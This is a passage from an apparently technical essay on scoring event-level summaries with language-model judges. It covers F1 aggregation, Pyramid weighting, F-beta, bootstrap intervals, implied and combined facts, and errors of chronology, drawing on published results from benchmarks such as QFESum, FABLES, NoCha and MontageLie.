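One of the queries in QFESum, the news collection described earlier, concerns the arrest of and charges against the Libyan leader Muammar Gadhafi. The reference has five events. Hu and Wang give these results for their own system, SHC, and for FG-RAG:

| System | Generated events | Matches | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHC | 13 | 3 | 23.1 | 60.0 | 6/18 = 33.3 |
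| FG-RAG | 26 | 4 | 15.4 | 80.0 | 8/31 = 25.8 |

FG-RAG's summary contained twice as many events as SHC's and matched one more reference event. Its recall was 20 points higher, but its F1 was lower. Even if FG-RAG had matched all five reference events with the same number of generated events, its F1 would have been 10/31, or 32.3%, still below SHC's.

With the shortcut, adding an event that has a probability p of matching gives an expected F1 of 2(M + p) ÷ (G + R + 1). Adding the event raises expected F1 only if p is greater than M ÷ (G + R), which is half the current F1. For SHC's Gadhafi summary, this threshold is one in six. FG-RAG's summary has 13 more events than SHC's but only one more match, and that rate of one in 13 is below the threshold.

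A weak summary has a low threshold for adding events. At an F1 of 0.12, roughly SHC's average on QFESum, an event with a 7% chance of matching is worth adding. A developer who tunes a poor system for F1 may therefore end up with long summaries full of doubtful events.

Length also limits F1, because M can't exceed the smaller of G and R. QFESum's references average 21.5 events and FG-RAG's summaries average 47.0. At those lengths, F1 can't exceed 0.63 even if every reference event has a match. For SHC, whose summaries average 28.0 events, the limit is 0.87.

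More events don't guarantee higher recall, though. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, Topic_TLS averaged 40.5 events per summary and had a recall of 6.8%, while GraphRAG averaged 16.3 events and had a recall of 10.7%. Jafari and colleagues found a similar pattern in long answers to LongFact questions. Qwen2.5-7B wrote 5.3 claims per reference fact and Mistral-7B wrote 4.6, but Mistral-7B had higher recall (37.9% versus 34.7%). They conclude that longer answers are neither necessary nor sufficient for better factuality.

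### Combining many summaries

There are three common ways to turn the results for many summaries into one F1:

- **Pool the events:** add up M, G and R over all summaries, then calculate F1 once.
- **Average precision and recall:** average each of them over the summaries, then take the harmonic mean of the two averages.
- **Average F1:** calculate F1 for each summary, then average those values.

The choice can change which system wins. Suppose two systems each summarise a short conversation, with five reference events, and a long one, with 20:

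| | Short conversation | Long conversation |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 4 of 5 generated events match | 6 of 20 generated events match |
| System B | 1 of 1 generated event matches | 16 of 40 generated events match |

| Method | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Pool the events | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Average precision and recall | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Average F1 | 0.55 | 0.43 |

System B wins under pooling because the long conversation contains most of the events, and B did better on it. When we average F1, both conversations count equally, and B loses its lead because its summary of the short conversation contains just one event.

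B's 0.58 is harder to justify. B has a precision of 1.0 on the short conversation and a recall of 0.8 on the long one. Averaging precision and recall before computing F1 combines these two strengths, although no single summary has both. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, analysed this effect for classifiers, averaging over categories instead of summaries. They proved that the F1 of averaged precision and recall is never lower than the averaged F1, and can be up to 0.5 higher. Their algebra also applies to summaries. With one-to-one matching, the two scores differ when a system's summaries are too long for some references and too short for others.

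Opitz and Burst recommend averaging F1, but Forman and Scholz (2010), in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, recommend pooling. Forman and Scholz studied classifiers tested on several portions of one dataset. In one example, the three methods gave 58% (pooling), 73% (averaged precision and recall) and 69% (averaged F1). In their simulations, pooling was the only method almost free of bias. However, those portions are arbitrary pieces of a single test, whereas someone may read a summary on its own, so averaging F1 seems the better default for summaries. Pooling makes sense for measuring how many events a system gets right overall.

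Published results use different methods, often without saying so clearly. For SHC, Hu and Wang report an average precision of 11.63, an average recall of 15.27 and an F1 of 12.21. The harmonic mean of the two averages is:

2 × 11.63 × 15.27 ÷ (11.63 + 15.27) = 13.20

The published 12.21 is lower, as we would expect if it is an average of F1 values. UnstructBase, another system in the study, has an F1 of 1.92, below both its precision (2.48) and its recall (2.67). An average of F1 values can be that low, whereas the harmonic mean of 2.48 and 2.67 would lie between them.

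SHC's 12.21 is exactly the mean of its scores on the eight news topics, although some topics have 8 queries and others 21. If the topic scores are plain averages over queries, counting every query equally would give SHC 11.45 and FG-RAG 10.44, reducing SHC's lead from 1.5 points to 1.0.

Wang and colleagues calculate precision and recall over their whole collection of video clips, then compute F1 from those two figures. GPT-4o's precision of 43.4 and recall of 35.7 give the published F1 of 39.2.

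How F1 is calculated can change which model ranks higher. Jafari and colleagues average over prompts, and GPT-4o-mini has a higher F1 than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (8.6 to 8.2) on LongForm, a set of prompts that a language model wrote to fit existing documents. Taking the harmonic mean of each model's published precision and recall instead would put Gemini ahead, 12.4 to 11.8.

### Empty summaries and empty references

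A model may return nothing, or a stretch of conversation may contain no events worth recording. Some of the fractions then have a denominator of zero:

| Case | Precision | Recall | Shortcut F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty summary, reference has events | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| Summary has events, empty reference | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| Both empty | undefined | undefined | undefined |

Software usually replaces an undefined value with zero or skips the case. Forman and Scholz describe a classifier that found nothing in one of four test portions. Its average F1 was 67% when that portion counted as zero and 89% when it was skipped. Skipping empty summaries would reward a model for writing nothing about difficult conversations, much as FActScore rewards refusals.

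An F1 of 0 is reasonable when only the summary or only the reference contains no events. When neither contains any, the model was right to write nothing, so F1 should be 1. A single invented event is then enough to lower F1 from 1 to 0 when the reference is empty. If a test includes many periods with no events, it is clearer to score them separately and report how often the model invented something.

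### Weighting events by importance

F1 gives a lost job and a pottery course equal weight. *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (Nenkova and Passonneau, 2004) introduced the Pyramid method, in which several people summarise the same material and annotators break the summaries into content units no longer than a clause. A unit's weight is the number of writers who included it.

In their example, four people summarised articles about the Lockerbie bombing. All four wrote that two Libyans had been accused of it, so that unit has a weight of 4. The year of the indictment, 1991, has a weight of 3 because three people included it.

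The score compares a summary with the best possible summary of the same size:

Pyramid score = D ÷ Max

D is the total weight of the units in the summary, where any unit that no writer included has a weight of zero. Max is the highest total that the same number of units could reach.

Suppose four people summarise Maria's year, and their summaries contain these units:

| Unit | Weight |
|---|---|
| She lost her job | 4 |
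| She moved to Leeds | 4 |
| She adopted a dog | 3 |
| Her dog fell ill | 2 |
| She began a pottery course | 1 |
| She likes Leeds | 1 |

The generated summary has six units, made up of the invented baking prize and every unit in the table except the dog's illness. D is 4 + 4 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 13. The best six units total 15, so the score is 13/15, or 0.87. The statement that Maria likes Leeds now earns some credit because one of the four writers included it.

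With weights, a two-unit summary that mentions the lost job and the move scores 8/8, while one that mentions the pottery course and her liking for Leeds scores 2/8. Without weights, both would have a precision of 1, a recall of 2/6 and an F1 of 0.50.

Because Max depends on the summary's length, a short summary can score 1 while leaving out most of the year, as the one with the job and the move does. Dividing D by the total weight of all the units instead gives a weighted recall, which is 8/15 for that summary and 2/15 for the other.

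Nenkova and Passonneau also tested how many writers the method needs. For each of three news topics, they had ten human summaries of about 100 words, and they used rankings based on nine writers as the standard. With a single writer's summary as the reference, the rankings of five summaries had an average correlation of 0.41 with that standard. With four writers, the correlation was 0.87, and two clearly different summaries no longer came out in the wrong order. They recommend four or five writers for material like theirs.

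Event-level scoring often relies on one reference, which can hide disagreement about which events belong in a summary. In QFESum, three annotators chose the events for each reference and agreed 75% of the time on average. Where they disagreed, the third annotator made the final decision, so each query had a single list. The Pyramid method would have kept the disagreements as weights.

The main drawback is the work of writing and annotating several summaries. Nenkova and Passonneau also acknowledge that the score does not reflect the order of the units or how they depend on one another.

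Jafari and colleagues replace the writers with the language-model ratings described earlier, which run from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question (r) and for salience, or centrality to the topic (s). The weight of a fact and the recall are then:

importance = α × (r − 1)/4 + β × (s − 1)/4

weighted recall = total importance of the covered facts ÷ total importance of all reference facts

The settings α and β determine how much each rating counts, and Jafari and colleagues set both to 1 in their combined score. Suppose Maria's move gets two ratings of 5 and the pottery course gets two ratings of 2, so their weights are 2 and 0.5. A summary that covers only the move then has a weighted recall of 2/2.5, or 0.80, compared with an ordinary recall of 0.50. A fact with two ratings of 1 has a weight of 0.

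The experiment tested six models on 583 prompts: 183 for biographies and 200 each from LongFact and LongForm. Jafari and colleagues ranked the facts by importance and measured recall for the top fact, the top five and the full list. The models were better at covering the few most important facts than the whole set. For the top fact, ranking by salience alone worked about as well as the combined score, which suggests that models usually mention whatever is most prominent. On the full list, the combined score consistently gave higher recall than salience alone, but relevance alone often matched or slightly exceeded it.

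Jafari and colleagues take these results as support for the combined score, but higher model scores don't show that a set of weights is better. That would require testing whether the weights match people's views of what matters, which their experiment didn't do.

### F-beta when omissions cost more

Sometimes the events are equally important but the two kinds of error are not. If a nurse reads a summary of a patient's week before a shift, a missing fall may do much more harm than an unnecessary line about lunch. F-beta (Fβ) adjusts the balance with a number β:

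Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

With one-to-one matching, this becomes:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × M ÷ (G + β² × R)

F1 is the Fβ score with β = 1. In the denominator of Fβ, each missed reference event (an omission) counts β² times as much as each unmatched generated event (an addition). One omission therefore counts as much as four additions in F2, while one addition counts as much as four omissions in F0.5.

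For the Gadhafi summaries, the results are:

| Score | SHC | FG-RAG |
|---|---|---|
| F0.5 | 26.3 | 18.3 |
| F1 | 33.3 | 25.8 |
| F2 | 45.5 | 43.5 |
| F3 | 51.7 | 56.3 |

SHC still scores higher on F2, even though FG-RAG's recall is 20 points higher. FG-RAG overtakes it at a β of about 2.3, where one omission counts as much as 5.2 additions. FG-RAG's 13 extra events produced one more match, so an evaluator who prefers its summary is giving omissions roughly that much weight.

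Christen, Hand and Kirielle stress in *A Review of the F-Measure* that different measures can lead to very different choices, so the measure should match the objective. Powers (2015) considers the whole F family unsuitable for most uses. At a minimum, evaluators should choose β before they see the results, and publish precision and recall so that others can apply a different balance. F-beta also counts both invented events and true events missing from the reference as false positives, and a high β reduces the effect of both on the score. The nurse would still need a separate check of faithfulness.

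### Confidence intervals

A system tested on ten conversations would get a somewhat different score on ten others. A 95% confidence interval shows how large that variation is likely to be. Over repeated samples, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way should contain the true value.

The standard formulas for a percentage don't work for F1, which combines two percentages. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, describes the usual alternative, the *bootstrap*, which draws new samples from the existing data. For summaries, it works like this:

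1. Record the match counts, G and R for each conversation.
2. Draw as many conversations as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep all the events of a conversation together.
3. Calculate F1 for this sample, using the same averaging method as for the main result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 1,000 times.
5. Sort the results. With 1,000 samples, the 25th and 975th values are the ends of the interval.

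To compare two systems, draw the same conversations for both and record the difference in F1 each time.

Drawing single events instead would be a mistake, because events in the same summary aren't independent. If a model confuses the two speakers, it may get several events wrong at once. A noisy transcript can affect the whole summary, and under one-to-one matching, one event can take another's only possible match. Ten conversations with 36 reference events each therefore provide much less information than 360 unrelated events would. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) describes a sliding scale that ranges from counting a whole group as one observation, when its results always agree, to counting each result separately, when they are unrelated.

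With m events per summary and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance is approximately 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as for independent events, by a standard formula. With 36 events per summary and a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 4.5 times as large. The 360 events then give about as much information as 80 independent ones, and the interval should be about twice as wide.

The effect is smaller when groups are small. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, compares proposals in 200 groups of six pairs. Resampling whole groups instead of single pairs widened the intervals by 11% to 27%, but the ranking of the models stayed the same in all 10,000 samples.

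The choice of group matters for QFESum, whose 104 queries cover only eight news topics. Queries on the same topic draw on the same collection of articles, so the topic is the safest unit to resample. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, SHC has a higher F1 than FG-RAG on five of the eight topics, and its average lead is 1.5 points. Resampling the topics gives that lead an interval of roughly −0.3 to 3.3 points. Because the interval includes zero, the test doesn't establish that SHC would also outscore FG-RAG on other news stories.

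Even that interval is probably too narrow. In Anglin's simulations, the simple percentile bootstrap was among the least accurate methods for small samples, and its intervals sometimes contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. Anglin's remedy adds a few imaginary successes and failures to the data before resampling, which keeps a small sample from looking too certain. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) provides a formula for F1 that accounts for groups without resampling, but its approximation needs many groups. For a test with eight topics or ten conversations, adding more topics or conversations would help more than refining the formula.

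Resampling also leaves the matches unchanged, so the interval doesn't include uncertainty about the judge. Replacing DeepSeek with Qwen raised SHC's F1 by about ten points, several times the width of the interval above.

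## Facts that are implied or combined

A summary often combines facts instead of repeating them. Suppose Maria's summary gains a seventh statement, G7: "Maria was out of work for about two months". The reference has no such event, but a reader can infer it from R2 (she lost her job on 10 April) and R4 (she moved to Leeds in June because she had found work there). G7 can raise or lower the score, depending on how much of the reference the judge considers at once.

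### How a correct inference becomes an error

In one-to-one matching, the judge compares G7 with each reference event in turn and finds none that describes two months without work, so G7 counts as an error, like the invented baking prize. A judge that checks G7 against the whole reference can combine R2 and R4 and accept it.

| Summary and method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without G7, either method | 4/6 | 4/5 | 0.73 |
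| With G7, one-to-one matching | 4/7 | 4/5 | 0.67 |
| With G7, entailment against the whole reference | 5/7 | 4/5 | 0.75 |

Recall stays at 4/5 because G7 doesn't cover the one event that the summary had missed, the dog's illness.

A summary can also imply a reference event without stating it. Suppose the model leaves out G2, the redundancy, but keeps G7. The summary no longer mentions a lost job, but still states that Maria spent about two months out of work and started a new job in June. One-to-one matching finds three pairs, for an F1 of 0.55. A lenient judge that reads the whole summary will probably accept R2 as implied, which gives a precision of 4/6, a recall of 4/5 and an F1 of 0.73. A strict judge will reject R2 because Maria might have resigned and the summary doesn't give the day, which lowers recall to 3/5 and F1 to 0.63.

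In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) score recall in a way that allows for implied or combined facts. They prompt a language model for all the facts it can produce about a subject, such as Martin Luther King, and collect reference facts from Wikipedia and the web. The judge then checks whether each reference fact follows from all of the model's statements together. For precision, the judge is given only the ten short passages that a search component ranks as most relevant to a statement, so it could reject a sound inference if the search finds only half of the evidence. On a sample of 200 decisions, the judge's decisions matched people's 83% of the time.

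### Strict entailment, ordinary inference and guesswork

Inferences differ in how safe they are, as these three statements about Maria's spring show:

| Kind | Statement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Strict entailment | She started a pottery course after she lost her job | R2 gives 10 April and R3 gives May, so it can't be false if they are true |
| Ordinary inference | She was out of work for about two months (G7) | Most readers would accept it, but she could have had a temporary job in May |
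| Guesswork | She took up pottery to cope with losing her job | It is plausible, but the reference doesn't give her reason |

The argument for crediting strictly entailed statements is that they can be wrong only if the reference is wrong. But even a few events can entail many other statements. Maria's summary has four correct events in four different months, so a model could add six true statements about which event came before which. Precision would rise from 4/6 to 10/12 and F1 from 0.73 to 0.82, although a reader would learn nothing new. One way to prevent this is to leave supported inferences out of the count. G7 would then have no effect on the score, and F1 would stay at 0.73.

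Ordinary inference is harder to exclude, because people rely on it whenever they read. In *Entailed Between the Lines*, Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025) describe a shopper who has forgotten to bring a bag and grumbles about having to buy one. A reader concludes, without being told, that the shop doesn't give bags away. The paper classifies such conclusions as implied entailment, and those that follow from the wording and grammar alone as explicit entailment.

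However, it can be very hard to tell a fair inference from an unsupported one. In another of their examples, Teresa asks whether Alicia wants to hang out later, and Alicia answers that she could do with a stiff drink. In their dataset, "Alicia hopes to spend time with Teresa later" counts as entailed, but "Alicia would benefit from a night out" does not. Careful judges could easily disagree about either statement.

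An ordinary inference can also be false even though the reference supports it. If the messages mention that Maria worked in a café in May, but the reference writers left that out, G7 is false but still counts as correct in event precision. Only checking G7 against the messages would reveal the mistake.

Summaries of conversations often contain guesses because speakers don't spell out what they both know. For *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024) had fact-checkers look for unsupported passages in summaries of short everyday dialogues. In one dialogue, Greg and Betsy argue about who will collect Johnny from kindergarten, and GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son", which neither of them says. Such guesses from circumstantial evidence made up about 38% of the errors by GPT-4 and the smaller Alpaca, but only 1% of the errors by BART, an older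 model trained specifically to summarise.

Ferracane and colleagues argue that such a guess may be reasonable in everyday conversation, where it can make a summary easier to follow. They add that a guess matters far more when a model infers from a discussion of blood sugar that a patient has diabetes. Giving credit in either case would reward a model for stating guesses as facts. It seems better to count guesses as unsupported and list them separately, so that readers can decide how much they matter.

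Without instructions on how to treat implied facts, a model judge may treat them differently from people. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) describes a judge that marked down interpretations of people's remarks for adding information "not explicitly stated", even where human raters thought the inference accurate. The judge also gave top marks to some responses that repeated the topic of a remark but hardly interpreted it. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, report that a specialised seven-billion-parameter checker rejected the claim that water boils at 100°C when the document gave the boiling point as 212°F.

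Training data may be part of the cause. Havaldar and colleagues estimate that implied cases make up only 4% to 16% of the entailments in four standard datasets. They trained T5-XXL on each dataset separately. All four trained models recognised at least 90% of explicit entailments, but three recognised only 50% to 53% of implied ones, and the fourth recognised 71%. T5-XXL is an old model, so these results are weak evidence about current general-purpose judges, but small checkers trained on the same data may have the same weakness.

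Havaldar and colleagues suggest that summary evaluation would benefit from separate labels for explicit and implied entailment. A judge could label each generated event as stated, inferred or unsupported, and the evaluator could report precision twice, first counting inferred events as correct and then counting them as incorrect. For Maria's seven-event summary, the two values would be 5/7 and 4/7.

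### Generalisation

Summaries also replace several events with one broad statement. Suppose a reference lists three events (Maria lost her job, her car broke down and her dog fell ill) and the whole summary is "Maria had several setbacks". The score can be almost anything:

| Matching rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, lenient judge | 1/1 | 1/3 | 0.50 |
| Two-way entailment, judge requires the details | 1/1 | 0/3 | 0 |
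| Two-way entailment, judge accepts the broad statement for every event | 1/1 | 3/3 | 1 |

The middle row is the easiest to defend, because someone who read the summary wouldn't know about the job, the car or the dog. The last row gives a perfect score to a summary that names no event.

When the two texts are swapped, the reference mentions only "several setbacks" and the summary names all three. The strict form of two-way entailment then gives a recall of 1/1 and a precision of 0/3, because "several setbacks" doesn't entail any of the specific ones. The summary is more informative than the reference, but its F1 is 0 even if every detail in it is true. Reference writers can avoid this by naming the events.

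Broad statements are also awkward to verify, because a judge has to read everything they cover. Rao and Callison-Burch quote GPT-4o-mini's reasoning about the claim that customers considered a restaurant's food subpar. The model accepted the claim after citing one review that called the food horrible and another that criticised the broth. Two bad reviews are not enough to establish what customers in general thought, because a judge would also have to look for good ones.

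### True facts that form a false whole

A Llama 2 chat model wrote a biography of Dick Hanley that says he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The biography combines two people of that name, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football figure who died in 1970. It still has a FActScore of 100%, because Wikipedia supports every fact in the text.

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, designed D-FActScore to detect such mixtures. It works as follows:

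1. Split the biography into atomic facts, as FActScore does.
2. Put facts in the same group if a reader with no other knowledge would think that they describe the same person.
3. Find the one Wikipedia page that best fits each group.
4. Check every fact in the group against that page only.

D-FActScore = facts that their group's page supports ÷ all facts

The Hanley biography reads as the life of one man, so all its facts form one group. Whichever page the scorer chooses for that group, the facts about the other man fail. If a text clearly describes two people with the same name, its facts form two groups and it is not penalized for covering both.

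To test the method, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that Wikipedia lists for more than one person, 4.6 on average. They gave each model five Wikipedia passages found by searching for a name, and asked for a biography. Annotators then scored 100 biographies from each of three models, all from 2023:

| Model | FActScore, people | D-FActScore, people | D-FActScore, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 96.3 |
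| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 88.5 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 86.4 |

Llama beats Tulu on FActScore but falls behind it on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee explain that Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which keeps each fact accurate, whereas Tulu was better at distinguishing between the people. Automatic D-FActScore ranks the three models in the same order as the annotators did but understates the drop from FActScore. For Llama, the drop is 9 points with automatic scoring and 16 with human scoring.

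A scorer could use the same grouping when a conversation mentions two Marias, so that only Maria Lopez's reference events can support a claim about her. Grouping by person won't detect true events presented in a false order or with a false cause. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) build this kind of deception from accurate statements.

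### Book summaries and indirect evidence

The examples so far have needed two or three facts, but in a novel, the evidence for or against one sentence of a summary may lie in scenes hundreds of pages apart. In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired 14 people who had already read one or more of 26 recent novels, and had them check 3,158 claims from five language models' summaries of those books. The readers judged 91% of Claude 3 Opus's claims faithful, and 69% of those by Mixtral, the weakest of the five.

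Kim and colleagues analysed 205 of the unfaithful claims. The book directly contradicted 37% of them, but 50% took indirect reasoning to reject. For instance, one summary said that a character stirred up tensions with a palace server. No single sentence in the book could settle that claim, and the reader rejected it on the grounds that the scene only showed someone being protective and nothing in the book implied tension.

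True claims could also be hard to document. One reader said that 20 or 30 quotations would have fitted some of the broader statements. Another could tell at once whether a claim about the scars of colonialism was true but struggled to find a passage that proved it, because the theme was implicit.

The researchers then tried model judges on 723 claims from seven of the books, 69 of them unfaithful. The table shows how well each judge identified the two kinds of claim:

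| Judge and evidence | F1, faithful claims | F1, unfaithful claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, quotations chosen by readers | 0.675 | 0.259 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, five passages found by search | 0.779 | 0.249 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, whole book | 0.932 | 0.386 |
| Claude 3 Opus, whole book | 0.955 | 0.582 |

The 0.955 is barely better than the 0.950 a judge would score on faithful claims by accepting every claim unread, because most claims are faithful. The last column is a better test, and Kim and colleagues conclude that even the best judge was too unreliable to use. Judges also did worse with the readers' own quotations than with the whole book. A short quotation can be enough for a reader who knows the story but too little for a judge given only the quotation.

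This affects which evidence to give the judge in event-level scoring. A short reference fits easily into one prompt, so the judge can read all of it. If the evaluator also checks faithfulness, supplying the full source is safer than supplying a few retrieved passages, at least when the source is short enough.

### Multi-step verification with newer models

Later models handle combined evidence better than those of 2024, but the difficulty remains. One sign of progress comes from NoCha, a set of 1,001 pairs of claims about recent novels. Each pair has one true claim and one false one, and a model gets credit only if it labels both correctly, so random guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) reproduces the instructions to the claim writers, which asked for false claims with some truth in them. The false claim given as an example says that Martha marries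 an art broker "despite" her romance with Patrick, but the romance began after the wedding.

Yu, Chung and colleagues (2025) report in *PRELUDE* that language models had largely mastered the public part of NoCha by August 2025. They suspect that newer models had become familiar with the books, so some of the improvement may be memory rather than reasoning. Training on the task also helps. In *CLIPPER* (2025), it raised a small model's accuracy from 28% to 76% on the paper's own test of claims about books. Elaraby and Maheswari (2025) found in *SynClaimEval* that training models on claims that link several facts from a long document generalised better than training on simpler claims, though the gains in accuracy were modest.

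Yu and colleagues tried to keep models from answering from memory by testing them on 795 invented episodes from the earlier lives of characters in 13 novels. The model must decide whether each episode is consistent with the book. In one, Faria, the learned prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, secretly studies an Indian medical text in Goa. The annotators labeled it inconsistent because Faria never shows any medical expertise in the novel. For 88% of the episodes, the evidence is spread across more than one part of the book.

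The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an average F1 of 65.1, compared with 81.7 for people on a subset of the episodes. Models often gave the right answer for the wrong reason. The test is harder than matching events because an episode can be consistent with a book without appearing in it, but both require gathering scattered facts.

Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, tested combination more directly. They took scientific claims and made two kinds of false version. Ordinary false claims change something obvious, such as a number or the direction of a trend. In a false combination, the most prominent part is still supported, but the claim also asserts a relationship that the evidence contradicts when two or more parts of it are read together. These are the results for three of the eight commercial models, in per cent:

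| Model and evidence | True claims accepted | Ordinary false claims rejected | False combinations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, clinical trials | 80.2 | 94.1 | 88.7 |
| GPT-5.4, charts | 55.9 | 92.5 | 87.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, clinical trials | 75.7 | 91.6 | 86.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, charts | 52.6 | 94.8 | 83.1 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, clinical trials | 86.1 | 86.6 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, charts | 75.6 | 87.3 | 60.6 |

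All eight models rejected fewer false combinations than ordinary false claims, on these two datasets and on a third that used tables. GPT-5.4's rejection rate fell by only two to five points, while Gemini 3.0 Flash's fell by up to 27. But GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rejected nearly half of the true claims about charts, so they probably rejected some false combinations only because they tend to reject claims whether or not they are true.

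The team also tested whether the models were overlooking the relevant facts. Giving the models a list of those facts did not consistently help. Explaining how the facts relate to each other did help, and supplying the conclusions as well raised accuracy close to its maximum on the clinical trials and tables. The models evidently had the relevant facts but failed to combine them.

In the more recent *SciTrue* (2026), GPT-5.5 had an F1 of 84.5 on scientific claims about tables and figures, but its accuracy was only 69.9% when the test scored claims in pairs. Neither study covers summaries of stories or conversations, where a judge has to follow people through many scenes. Newer models may do better.

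When Liu and colleagues told Gemini 3.0 Flash to accept a claim only if the evidence supported every part, and in one version to list the parts first, the model rejected more false combinations but also more true claims. This put it close to Claude Sonnet 4.5's balance of errors. For a summary like Maria's, a stricter prompt would probably catch more false combinations but also reject more sound inferences like G7. An evaluator can measure both effects by writing a few dozen true inferences and false combinations from the reference and running the judge on them before scoring any summaries.

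## Errors of order, date and cause

Precision, recall and F1 depend only on how many events match, so they don't change when a summary puts the events in the wrong order. If we removed the dates from Maria's reference and summary, we could reorder the summary like this without changing its scores: "She took in a dog, started a pottery course, won a baking prize and moved to Leeds for a new job. She likes the city. Then she was made redundant."

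Four of the six generated events still match, so F1 is still 8/11, or 0.73. But a reader will conclude that Maria lost the new job in Leeds, when she lost her old one before she moved. The list of matches doesn't reveal the error, because the redundancy did happen and the judge was right to accept it.

### The order of telling and the order of events

A summary can use a flashback without getting the order of events wrong. "Maria moved to Leeds for a new job. She had lost her old one that spring" begins with the later event, but "had lost" shows that the job loss came first. The retold summary is wrong because its "then" puts the job loss after the move. Even without "then", most readers would assume that order, because a plain narrative normally runs forwards in time.

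A scorer therefore has to compare the order in which events happened according to each text. Numbering events by their position in the text would penalise the flashback and any summary that groups events by theme.

Splitting usually removes the information needed for this comparison. Both "then she was made redundant" and "she had been made redundant earlier" tend to become "Maria was made redundant". A strict judge could reject "Maria was made redundant after she moved to Leeds", but a prompt that asks for the smallest possible facts makes the splitter less likely to write that.

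A change of order can also suggest a false cause. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, Mike hits Amy, the couple break up, and Amy goes to the cinema with John. A text that puts the cinema first suggests that Mike hit Amy because she went there with John, although all three statements are true.

### MontageLie

Zheng and colleagues built a test called MontageLie to find out whether scorers notice such changes. It has 1,303 items, each with a source (a television transcript or a passage from a book) and a correct summary. They made the false summaries as follows:

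1. GPT-4o-mini splits the correct summary into events and lists them in chronological order.
2. A program shuffles the list until a chosen share of the event pairs is in the wrong order.
3. GPT-4o-mini writes a new text from the shuffled list, one event at a time. At each step, its instructions state that the new event happened after everything in the text so far.

Each item has four false versions. The easy version reverses 80% to 90% of the event pairs, the medium one 55% to 65%, the hard one 30% to 40%, and the "extreme hard" one only 5% to 15%. Maria's retold summary reverses a third of its pairs, so it would count as hard. Annotators checked 200 of the false versions and found that, at every level, at least 96% differed in meaning from the original and at least 98% kept its events intact.

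The results are areas under the ROC curve (ROC-AUC), given as percentages. The ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct summary gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with a tie counting as half. Perfect scoring gives 100, and random guessing gives 50.

| Scorer | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore with GPT-4o-mini | 50.85 | 51.06 | 50.24 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
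| ROUGE-1 | 53.92 | 54.06 | 53.77 | 54.11 | 53.96 |
| AlignScore, sentence by sentence | 56.51 | 56.89 | 56.82 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
| Qwen3-32B, whole text | 65.80 | 65.80 | 63.13 | 59.24 | 63.49 |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole text | 68.77 | 66.39 | 63.17 | 58.57 | 64.23 |

FActScore does no better than chance, and a more capable judge wouldn't help. Every individual fact in a false version is true, so even a perfect judge would give it the same score as the correct summary. When the same GPT-4o-mini reads the whole source and the whole summary and gives one rating for consistency, it reaches 64.23. This is clearly better than the 50 expected by chance, but the model still rates the false version higher in more than a third of comparisons.

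Even 64.23 may slightly overstate how well a whole-text judge detects errors of order. ROUGE-1 ignores word order and still scores 53.96, so the false versions must differ from the correct ones in wording as well as order. The judge could be relying on some of these wording differences.

MontageLie also includes a paraphrase of each text, written by GPT-4o-mini, that changes the order or style of the telling, for example with flashbacks, but keeps the meaning. Zheng and colleagues found that scorers rated the paraphrases much like the originals, and concluded that the scorers are robust to such changes. FActScore's robustness to flashbacks is not a strength, though, because it results from ignoring order.

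### What newer models notice

The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and GPT-4o-mini was a small model even then. A current model would probably do better as a whole-text judge. The closest evidence on stronger models is in *InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models can name the kind of error in a text. One kind is a reversed link, where the text keeps both events but reverses the cause or sequence that connects them. For example, "she moved to Leeds because she had found work there" would become "she found work in Leeds because she had moved there".

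| Model, without worked examples in the prompt | Reversed links named correctly | Correct texts labelled as correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.3% | 84.9% |
| o3 | 0.0% | 80.2% |
| GPT-5 | 16.7% | 41.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.7% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, without reasoning | 26.7% | 81.0% |
| InFi-Checker, based on Llama | 86.7% | 89.3% |
| InFi-Checker, based on Qwen | 88.9% | 88.0% |

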